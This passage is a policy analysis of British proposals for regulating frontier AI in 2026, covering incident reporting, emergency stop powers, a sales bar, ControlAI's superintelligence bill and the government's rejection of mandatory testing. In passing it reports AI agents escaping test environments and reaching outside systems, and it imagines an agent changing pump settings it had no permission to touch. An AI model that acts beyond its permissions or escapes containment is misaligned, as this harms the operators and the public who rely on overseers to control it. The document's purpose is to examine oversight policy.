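OpenAI did not report the RubyGems episode to the EU, which suggests that a reporting duty should be triggered by specific events and leave little to the company's judgment. A British Act could require a report whenever an agent reaches a system outside its test environment, even if it does no damage. AISI would get some trivial reports, but that is a minor drawback if it hears about the serious ones in May instead of July.

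Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its January incident by searching old transcripts in August, and a company that expected to be fined for what it found might search less thoroughly. A law could reduce penalties for companies that promptly report their own accidents and reserve heavy penalties for concealment.

### The power to stop a release

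If AISI concludes that a model is too dangerous to sell and the developer disagrees, the developer currently decides. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. It lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as another gap.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to have emergency powers over AI. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that peers had also called for powers to shut down dangerous systems. Howse wrote in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to systems that pose serious national security risks.

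An emergency power would let ministers act against whoever runs or supplies a dangerous system once a threat had appeared. It would therefore interfere with far fewer companies than a rule requiring approval before every launch, but it would work only if someone noticed the danger in time.

The objection in Kelly's headline is that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. If a hospital trust runs its appointments on an American model and a minister switches the model off to stop one danger, the loss of the appointments system creates another. The trust could keep a second supplier or a manual system ready, but it would have to pay for that every year, even if the model is never switched off.

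Governments can also use such a power badly, as the US Commerce Department arguably did with Fable 5 in June. A British version would need written reasons, a time limit and a quick appeal to a judge.

### The remaining gaps

The first item on the committee's list is the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Companies currently set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so two developers can get similar test results for similar models and reach different decisions. Parliament could set a common standard, such as holding back any model that gives a non-expert substantial help in making a biological weapon. The drafters would then have to define "substantial", which experts already disagree about.

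Safeguards for irreversible release concern open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once they have published them. The committee says Chinese developers are producing more of these models and expects them to spread through the British economy because they are cheap.

On liability, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility for preventing harm to fall on "those who are best able to do so". A small recruitment firm, for example, might buy a model and find that it marks down older applicants. If the fault came from training, the firm could not have prevented it, yet its contract may make it pay all the costs. A law could stop developers from using contracts to pass such costs on to their customers. Developers would reply that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, which is a fair defence when a customer ignores the instructions but not when the same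 fault reaches every customer.

The last gap is whistleblower protection. The BIST Committee began its inquiry by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. A British law could protect staff in London offices. It could also give an engineer in San Francisco a confidential way to contact AISI, but it could not stop an American employer from suing the engineer.

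### Five approaches and one accident

The committee doubts that any single kind of law would be enough and describes five approaches that "may be necessary" together. These would apply differently if, for example, an agent built on an American model broke into a British hospital's network and copied patients' records.

Under targeted rules for known risks, a regulator would ask whether the developer had tested the model's hacking ability and reported earlier escapes. Such rules are clear, but they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw.

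A statutory duty to prevent harm would let the regulator ask whether a developer had done enough, even if no rule mentioned the particular failure. British health and safety law works similarly. Such a duty suits a technology that changes quickly, but companies would not know exactly what it required until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

A digital rights framework would give the patients protections and remedies. It would do little for the wider public if the agent had damaged something nobody in particular owns, such as confidence in online banking.

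A criminal law against misusing models would apply to someone who told the agent to attack the hospital, but it would not have helped in July, when nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

Finally, an international convention could make the same rules apply in California, where the developer is. The committee wants Britain to pursue one in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency, and published a call for evidence alongside its report. A convention would be the most valuable of the five options, but it is the only one that Parliament cannot bring about by itself. The committee therefore seems right to combine it with domestic law, which could start during the negotiations.

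### A bar on sales, and OpenAI's call for rules

Onwurah's proposal is much simpler. She would bar companies from selling a model in Britain if AISI had not tested it. The rule would apply when a company puts a model on the market, and companies that broke it would lose their British customers. By December, warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic had given her a further reason to act quickly (PoliticsHome, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026).

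Ministers could enforce a sales bar without having to collect a fine from a company with no British assets. Such a bar would have given Anthropic a reason to let AISI see Fable 5.1.

But an Act would need to define "skipped", because a company could hand over a model on Friday and launch it on Monday, leaving AISI little time to test it. AISI could also hold up a launch. If the law had required the hacking tests that AISI paused after its July incident, no new frontier model could lawfully have gone on sale in Britain for almost two months. An Act would need to let a sale go ahead if the company had co-operated and AISI had not finished by a deadline, unless a minister intervened.

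In September OpenAI called for binding rules on the few frontier developers. That scope is close to the "handful of companies" Labour proposed to regulate in 2024, and it would leave ordinary businesses alone. A large company's request for regulation deserves some suspicion, since it can afford lawyers and its next competitor may not. A threshold high enough to exclude small developers would address most of that concern. OpenAI's position weakens the claim that frontier companies see any binding rule as a reason to leave, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a British veto over its launches.

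### ControlAI's ban on superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI has gone furthest by writing a complete bill. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate an artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The term usually means an AI far more capable than people.

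Nobody could wait for such a system to exist before enforcing the ban, so most of the bill concerns "precursors", of which there are three kinds:

- Resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers of AI computing would have to record who uses it, how much and, as far as they know, for what.
- Skills, meaning hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these, for example by filtering training data.
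- "Accelerants", starting with automated AI research. Deliberately pursuing this would be a crime.

An individual who developed a superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be:

0.10 × £20 billion = £2 billion

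A court could fine this company up to a further 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued, or about £2.7 million a day. It would also have to order the model's weights forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed. The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of turnover, with no prison sentence.

The bill would affect much more than superintelligence, and ordinary progress at a frontier company could put its executives at risk of prison. If a developer's work produces a material improvement in a precursor skill, a court must presume a substantial risk that the work could help to develop a superintelligence. An expert might well call GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 on AISI's hacking tasks material. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or unreasonably went ahead, but breaking the official precautions would normally be enough to prove this.

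Supporters could reply that this is intended, since the bill's stated purpose includes restricting precursors. They could add that hacking skill is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a ban on its most dangerous form has to block some useful work. That position is coherent, but it means the bill is a proposal to halt a large part of frontier development in Britain, and people who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise they are also supporting this.

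The rule on automated research covers only AI that works with "material autonomy", meaning it sets or shapes the objectives or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. A company could comply by having people read and approve the objectives and methods before each material stage.

The bill's biggest weakness is that it creates an offence only when a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work happens in Britain. OpenAI could legally train the same model in Texas if it did all the work abroad. Google DeepMind would probably be the most affected company because its headquarters are in London, but it could move the work. ControlAI's solution is to require the Home Secretary to seek an international ban and hold at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months. Until some other countries joined, the domestic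 ban would mainly serve as an example to them.

The drafting also contains a cross-reference error that would be easy to correct. The penalty for ignoring the official precautions refers to section 13(7), which requires the minister to review the rules, but the offence is in section 13(9). As written, the fine is attached to no offence.

Several of the enforcement powers would be useful even in a law that banned nothing. Inspectors could require access to a company's system, test it without the company watching, and stop the company from keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop using a system for up to six months, even if the company had broken no law, and could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. The order would have to state the evidence for it. The bill provides no special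 appeal, so a company would have to challenge the order through judicial review.

A ban on superintelligence has support in Parliament but seems unlikely to become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and that the government called it the wrong approach.

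### Powers in the cyber bill

Ministers had meanwhile been adding powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could apply to AI companies. In August the government proposed letting a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove its products. The sectors include energy, water, transport, health and data centres. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that the proposal is modelled on an earlier law on Huawei's equipment in 5G networks but has fewer safeguards for openness. Ministers would not have to publicly name the supplier or send it a copy of the order.

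In October the government tabled a clause aimed more directly at AI. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith objects that it arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it, which is a fair complaint about a power this broad.

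Smith also says that the clause would reach AI companies anywhere in the world, and that a model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier when, for example, an energy company uses the model. The power would then depend on a connection to an important British service, so it would not cover a developer merely because its chatbot was popular. Even with this clause under consideration, the BIST Committee wrote in November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

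| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Trigger | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onwurah's sales bar | Companies selling models in Britain | Sale of a model that skipped AISI | Loss of the British market |
| Supplier orders in the cyber bill | British companies in critical sectors | A minister's view that a supplier threatens national security | Orders to stop buying or remove products |
| AI clause in the cyber bill, as Smith reads it | Developers that count as critical suppliers | Use of their models by important services | Inspection, testing and penalties |
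| ControlAI's bill | Mainly people and companies working in Britain | Work on superintelligence or its precursors | Prison, fines and orders to stop |

### An American model on sale in Britain

One ordinary case illustrates most of the difficulties of writing a statute. A Californian company trains a model in Texas, runs it on American servers and sells access in Britain, where the company has no office. A software firm in Leeds uses the model to build an agent that manages hospital networks.

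Parliament would have to decide whether mandatory testing covers only the model or also the agent built on it. Testing only the model would not cover the agent's access to passwords and a command line. But if every agent had to be tested, thousands of firms would have to wait for the AI Security Institute, which has a little over 100 technical staff.

A reasonable division of responsibility would require the Californian company to submit the model to AISI with the strongest tools it offers customers, and to let AISI run it long enough to see what it can do. The company should also have to notify AISI when it releases much better tools for an old model, because such an upgrade can matter as much as new training. The firm in Leeds would be responsible for what it adds, such as the agent's permissions and monitoring. ControlAI's bill helpfully counts a system as having a skill "independently"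 even if a person provides it with resources or access, so a developer could not escape the rule by arguing that a customer had supplied the command line.

### Reaching a company abroad

The BIST Committee acknowledges that most developers of the strongest models are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. If the Californian company ignores a fine, a British court can do little. But the company's customers and their payments are in Britain. Ministers could order the hospitals to stop using the model, much as they could under the supplier powers in the cyber bill. Keeping the order secret would be a mistake here, because a developer can't submit a model or fix a fault if nobody tells it why it has lost its customers.

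Sales to British customers give Parliament less basis for regulating internal deployment, because a company's agents could escape from a test in Texas before anyone in Britain had bought the model. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to report serious incidents involving all its models, including unreleased ones. The company might dislike this, but filing a report costs far less than delaying a launch.

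A company might instead decide not to release a model in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures are at least as good an argument for regulation as for Smith's view that regulation already slows British access. Britain had no AI Act, yet the EU's rate was only four percentage points higher under the strictest AI law in the West. The comparison is rough, because the two places differ in more than their AI laws and companies lose a larger market by avoiding the EU. But it suggests that a modest testing duty would delay only a few models.

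Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing a law. Onwurah's committee warned in July that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, after American restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Because its access is already insecure, Britain might reasonably be more careful about giving companies another reason to stay away, which was roughly the position Reynolds took in December.

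### If the company publishes the weights

If the company puts the model online for anyone to download, there may be no sale for Onwurah's bar to prohibit, and the firm in Leeds can run the model on its own machines. An order to switch it off would have to go to every organisation with a copy.

Any duty to test an open-weight model would have to apply before its weights are published, and might reasonably be stricter than the duty for a closed model. AISI should also test the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them. An American developer with British customers for its other products might comply, but a Chinese developer with no British business has little reason to.

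The law could still apply to British organisations that use an open-weight model. Ministers could bar the model from critical services, and data centres could refuse to host it. Smith notes that a developer could become a critical supplier if an important service builds on its open-weight model, but it seems odd to impose duties on a developer that may not know the service exists. These measures would not stop criminals from running their own copies.

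Broad restrictions would also hurt legitimate users. Many small firms choose open-weight models because they are cheap and let firms keep data on their own systems. A rule covering only the few models with severe hacking or biological abilities would be easier to defend than one covering all open-weight models. Even the narrow rule would at best delay the spread of these abilities, because open-weight models are close behind closed ones.

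### Tester or regulator

AISI would be the natural body to enforce a testing law, because nobody else in Britain has the same skills. It could act on its own findings without first persuading another body, and companies would have to take its warnings more seriously if it could issue orders.

There are two good reasons to keep AISI separate from the regulator. First, companies tell AISI about weaknesses partly because it cannot punish them, so it hears more, and earlier, than regulators usually do. Taylor credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress on agents. Second, AISI had an incident of its own in July, and if it had been the regulator, it would have been responsible for investigating itself.

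A separate regulator should probably hold the powers to compel access, fine companies and delay releases, while AISI does the testing. As in Ritchie's version, AISI might then have to withhold an alarming finding from the regulator. Parliament could address this by listing a few kinds of findings that AISI must pass on, such as serious help with biological weapons or a model escaping from a test. AISI would share its other findings only with the company. Companies would then know before signing an agreement which results could be used against them. The regulator could also inspect AISI's test systems as well as the companies'.

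## Why the government rejected mandatory testing in December 2026

By 6 December, most of these proposals had been public for weeks, and the government had grown more willing to talk about new laws. But when Jonathan Reynolds appeared on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that day, he rejected the central proposal, a legal duty to let outsiders test frontier models before release. His main reason was that Britain could lose access to the models if it passed such a law.

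### September and October

In mid-September, shortly after Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 became public, the government warned through a spokesperson against assuming that the present rules would "always be sufficient". Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) took this to mean that new rules for frontier developers were possible. The statement went a little further than Narayan had in August by casting doubt on existing laws as well as voluntary testing.

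Narayan also published an article in the Times that month. On 23 September he sent Byrne a copy as a summary of the government's approach to regulation. His covering letter left every option open, including doing nothing, perhaps because ministers had not yet agreed among themselves. On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

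Meanwhile, Narayan was talking less about testing and more about defence. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Fortune asked him about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, he said the risks had grown and countries must build their defences. He had told MPs much the same in July, because Britain has no legal power over Chinese models that anyone can download.

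On 12 October Narayan promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary". In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology, but he also described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access to new models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was only a request, since no minister had the power to stop a release.

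In the speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors, and concluded that laws need experts to enforce them. That is a fair lesson, but the comparison works against the position the government took in December. An Act of Parliament allowed the inspectors of 1833 to enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI cannot examine a model unless its developer agrees.

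### The week before the interview

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of Commons select committee chairs, that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him calling this "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and published AISI's warning that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

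He also had evidence that AI was already causing harm. In the exchange that Byrne transcribed, he said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had just been attacked, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI.

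Despite this, he did not propose a testing law. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home. Reynolds's answer on the BBC was therefore in line with existing policy.

The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had taken a different position on Saturday 5 December, the day before the interview. She told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. She wanted this to become an established part of AI development, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She contrasted more than £2 trillion of annual worldwide spending on AI with the £80 million that she said AISI receives, according to Business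 Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That ratio of more than 25,000 to one exaggerates the problem, because much of the spending is on chips and data centres that AISI doesn't need to test, but it does show how small AISI's budget is.

In the published accounts, Metreweli called for a norm, which can exist without a statute, so Reynolds did not quite contradict her. But aviation and medicine are awkward examples for a government that opposes a legal duty, because the law requires assessment in both industries.

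### What Reynolds said

Reynolds said he understood why the public wanted clear action on AI safety, but that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He pointed out that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and said it would be "counterproductive" to lose access to them by taking a legal step. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that this was not something "any one country could pass a law for".

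Reynolds seems to have been answering two proposals at once. The first was to slow down frontier AI. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme that AI training should pause. Reynolds was right that Britain cannot bring about a slowdown alone, because Parliament can't halt training runs in other countries.

The other proposal, mandatory testing, would require much less. OpenAI could train its models as fast as it liked and would only have to give AISI some time with each one before launch. Britain's inability to slow the world's AI development is therefore not an argument against mandatory testing, and Reynolds's case against it depends almost entirely on the risk of losing access.

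### The access argument

Neither minister set this argument out in full, but Narayan's evidence in July and Reynolds's interview together supply four premises:

- The companies that make frontier models are foreign.
- They let AISI test their models because AISI is useful to them.
- A legal duty could make them stop, or keep their models out of Britain.
- Britain would be less safe without that access.

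In July Narayan was talking about AISI's chance to examine models before release, whereas Reynolds was talking about Britain's access to the models at all. British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter notes, so a rule that delayed a launch could affect many industries at once. Officials quoted by the Guardian feared that AISI could lose early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*.

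A law could damage AISI's access to AI models without affecting British customers' access, or the reverse. For example, Anthropic might go on selling Claude to British banks while giving AISI only the access the law required. Or it might give AISI full access and launch in Britain a month late. Evidence about one kind of access is therefore of little use in predicting the other.

### Foreign companies and British customers

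Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that none of the companies "are in this country from an incorporation or training point of view". This is roughly right, but one of the three companies he had named, Google DeepMind, is based in London. Although its parent company is American, it would find it harder to leave than OpenAI would.

Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. This seems correct, and it also answers another remark by Reynolds, who said that a country with regulations but no companies to apply them to is no better off than one with many companies and no regulations. Britain has plenty of companies to regulate, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to British customers. It lacks control over what happens inside their American laboratories, but that matters much less for a condition of sale.

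Metreweli's examples support Byrne's case. Britain buys many of its airliners and medicines from foreign manufacturers and still requires approval before anyone can fly or prescribe them. The examples also show that Britain does better when other countries accept the same tests. British regulators rely heavily on American checks of American aircraft, under agreements between the two countries, and drug companies sometimes launch later in smaller markets.

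### Why companies let AISI in

In July Narayan said that Britain had kept its access "as a result of capability, not statute". There is good evidence for this. AISI's testing is free and finds flaws that other testers miss, so companies have a reason to keep using it. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them.

But AISI's usefulness did not protect its access in September, when companies withheld new models because the White House wanted American agencies to go first. AISI had paused some of its cyber tests by then, but nobody gave that as the reason. It regained access after ministers lobbied Washington, and Narayan did not credit any new testing technique in the October statement. AISI's access depends at least as much on American permission as on its skill, and a British statute would not obviously make that permission harder to get.

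If companies submit models because AISI's work is valuable to them, it is also unclear why a law requiring them to continue would make them pull back. The law would not make the work less valuable. OpenAI, for example, would still want to know about a jailbreak before criminals found it.

The most likely reason is legal caution. If a regulator could delay a launch because of something an engineer told AISI, Anthropic's lawyers might want to approve every message to AISI first. This is a good reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator that enforces the law, but a weaker reason not to have a law.

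Companies may also co-operate because they expect regulation if they don't. If so, they have less reason to co-operate each time a minister rules out a testing law. It is hard to know how much this matters, because companies rarely admit it. But Narayan's warning in August made sense only if he thought the prospect of regulation might influence them.

### Would a legal duty drive them away?

In his main statement on this, Reynolds said it would be a problem if a law led Britain to lose access, but he left open how likely that was. Almost nobody disputes that losing access would be a problem. The case against mandatory testing holds only if the loss is fairly likely, or so damaging that even a small chance of it is too much.

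The best evidence comes from the EU. In figures cited by Smith, the share of model releases that companies delayed or withheld was only four percentage points higher there than in Britain. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference, the EU was far from cut off from new models, though the loss would matter if one of the missing models were the best of the year.

The EU's record is less encouraging on official access before release. AISI was testing Claude Mythos months before EU bodies got the model. The EU had no established equivalent of AISI for Anthropic to send a model to, which may explain the delay better than the AI Act does, though a minister could reasonably blame the EU for regulating before it built relationships. Britain would be adding a law to an existing testing relationship, which no country has tried, so the European comparison can't settle the question.

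Reynolds could also point out that Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. A company that puts up with European paperwork to reach some 450 million people might not do the same for fewer than 70 million. Narayan had effectively conceded this weakness in July, when he described a plan to secure chips, buy from more suppliers and develop British technology, which he hoped would give the country much more leverage in five years' time. That could be a reason to legislate later, when Britain would be harder to abandon, but the case for waiting is weaker if, as Burnham told MPs on 30 November, the decisive choices will be made in the present period.

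Rules shared with other countries would address the problem of size more directly. If Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia all accepted one set of tests, a developer could test a model once and sell it in all four markets, and would lose much more by refusing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, wants an international convention as well as British legislation, so it has an answer to Reynolds's complaint that no country can do this alone. Joint rules would take longer to agree, and they would not help if the US government ordered a company to keep its model from foreigners.

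The companies do not sound as if they are about to leave. OpenAI called for binding rules in September. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, and he told Byrne that people in the laboratories thought governments needed to intervene. "Even they are becoming worried," he said. It is odd for a government to report that developers are asking for intervention and then reject a modest version of it for fear of offending them, although companies can want rules in general and still object to a particular British one.

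The risk to Britain's access to AI models probably depends on what the law says. Britain might well lose some models if a new regulator could delay launches indefinitely, but that seems unlikely if companies had to give AISI a few weeks with a model, which most of the large Western companies have usually accepted anyway.

### What Britain would lose

Reynolds's strongest argument is that Britain needs these models to defend itself. In two government pilots, frontier AI helped to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. If attackers abroad had a better model than British defenders, they might find such flaws first.

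Losing AISI's early look would also matter because the National Cyber Security Centre would want to know what new AI tools can do before criminals have them. Constantin reports that AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could get through its hardest hacking test in five hours.

How much Britain would lose depends on how long it went without a model. If a testing rule made British customers wait a month, defenders would be a month behind. An Act could avoid even this delay by letting hospitals' security teams and the National Cyber Security Centre use the model while AISI was still testing it. It would be far worse if a developer withdrew permanently. Britain could then use other companies' models or open-weight ones, which are some months behind.

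After September, Britain's access looks insecure with or without a law, but with one Britain would at least have a legal claim to make. Reynolds spoke as if Britain had access now and would risk losing it by legislating.

The access argument is a good reason to be careful about a broad British law that lets one regulator block launches on its own. But it only weakly supports rejecting every legal duty to submit models, because that step relies on a prediction about how companies would behave, and ministers have offered little evidence for it. The argument is weaker still against a duty to report incidents, which would create some paperwork for developers but no delay.

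### Resilience rules as an alternative

The government was more willing to regulate the organisations that use AI. In October Narayan said that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could address AI-driven cyber-attacks and loss of control. They were looking at ways to identify and report near misses, reduce the risks that AI creates across organisations, and learn from incidents. He offered no finished text, but promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

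Suppose an AI agent that manages a water company's pumps changes pressure settings it has no permission to touch, and an engineer notices in time. Nobody is hurt and no customer complains, so today the company might tell no one. A rule on near misses could require a report, and other companies using the same agent could then check their own systems.

AISI would test the underlying model before release, without connecting it to any pumps, and might find that it tends to exceed its instructions when a task is hard. That warning would reach every future user at once. But a laboratory test can miss a fault that appears only when the model is used with this company's software and pumps.

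So the two would complement each other. Ministers probably find resilience rules easier because the duties fall on British operators, who can't move to California, and because the rules give American developers no reason to withhold a model. But the operator often can't find out why the agent misbehaved, because the water company has only its own logs and the developer holds the training records and knows whether the model did something similar in testing. Near-miss reports from essential services also wouldn't have revealed the July break-ins, which happened during tests by developers and AISI.

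The bill also leaves out the government's own services, so a private water company would have firmer duties than the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and increase fines. After the attack on the department, the government promised an amendment, but it would only commit the government to review whether its own services should come under the rules.

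The clause that the government tabled in October is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said. Smith reads it as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government could consistently support the clause while opposing mandatory testing, because a power to test certain suppliers of essential services is narrower than a duty to test every frontier model. But if a testing duty might drive American companies away, a broad power to inspect them might do so too.

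### The G20 presidency

Ministers' main alternative to a British testing law is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, for 2027, with the handover at a meeting in Miami. Burnham wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He has proposed four "guardrails" for it:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
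- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the Miami meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other governments. This is a sensible use of AISI, which has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body. Narayan also wants to explore whether British hardware companies can help with verification. For example, a chip might record how much computing a training run used, so that one country could check another's claims without seeing its code.

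The G20 suits the problem Reynolds described because both the United States and China are members. If they agreed to the same checks, no company could escape them by leaving Britain, and no government would have to worry much about its own developers falling behind. Having both countries as members will also make agreement hard to reach, because the G20 works by consensus and the US government changed its position on AISI's access twice within a few months. The G20 also cannot fine anyone for breaking an agreement.

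Parliament may still have to decide whether to make testing compulsory, even if Burnham gets his compact. The guardrail on independent experts is close to the testing that Reynolds does not want to require. If the G20 adopts it as a political promise, companies will be about as free to ignore it as they are to ignore their Seoul promises. Making it binding will require a law in each country, and Britain will have to write the kind of statute it rejected in December. Ministers could reply, correctly, that legislating after an agreement is safer than legislating before one, but a country that already had a working testing law could show the others how to write theirs.

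Despite the argument over the BBC interview, Byrne and the government both want international rules. They disagree mainly about what Britain should do while it waits for them. Burnham has kept the option of introducing some protections before the negotiations finish, Business Quarter reports, but he has not said which ones or what would prompt him to introduce them.

### Does the August offer still stand?

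Other regulation of AI remains possible. Narayan repeated his offer more firmly in October and has not withdrawn it, and the cyber bill may still include some AI-related duties. EconoTimes reports that Reynolds defended sector-based oversight, which leaves room for more rules on how hospitals or banks use AI.

In August the government said it would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. That offer no longer covers mandatory testing, at least for now, because Reynolds rejected the idea outright. His argument implies that a failure of voluntary testing would not be enough for ministers to make it mandatory, because a company that had already stopped sending its models to AISI could still threaten to stop selling them in Britain. Ministers would first have to believe that the company was bluffing, or that enough other countries would pass the same law.
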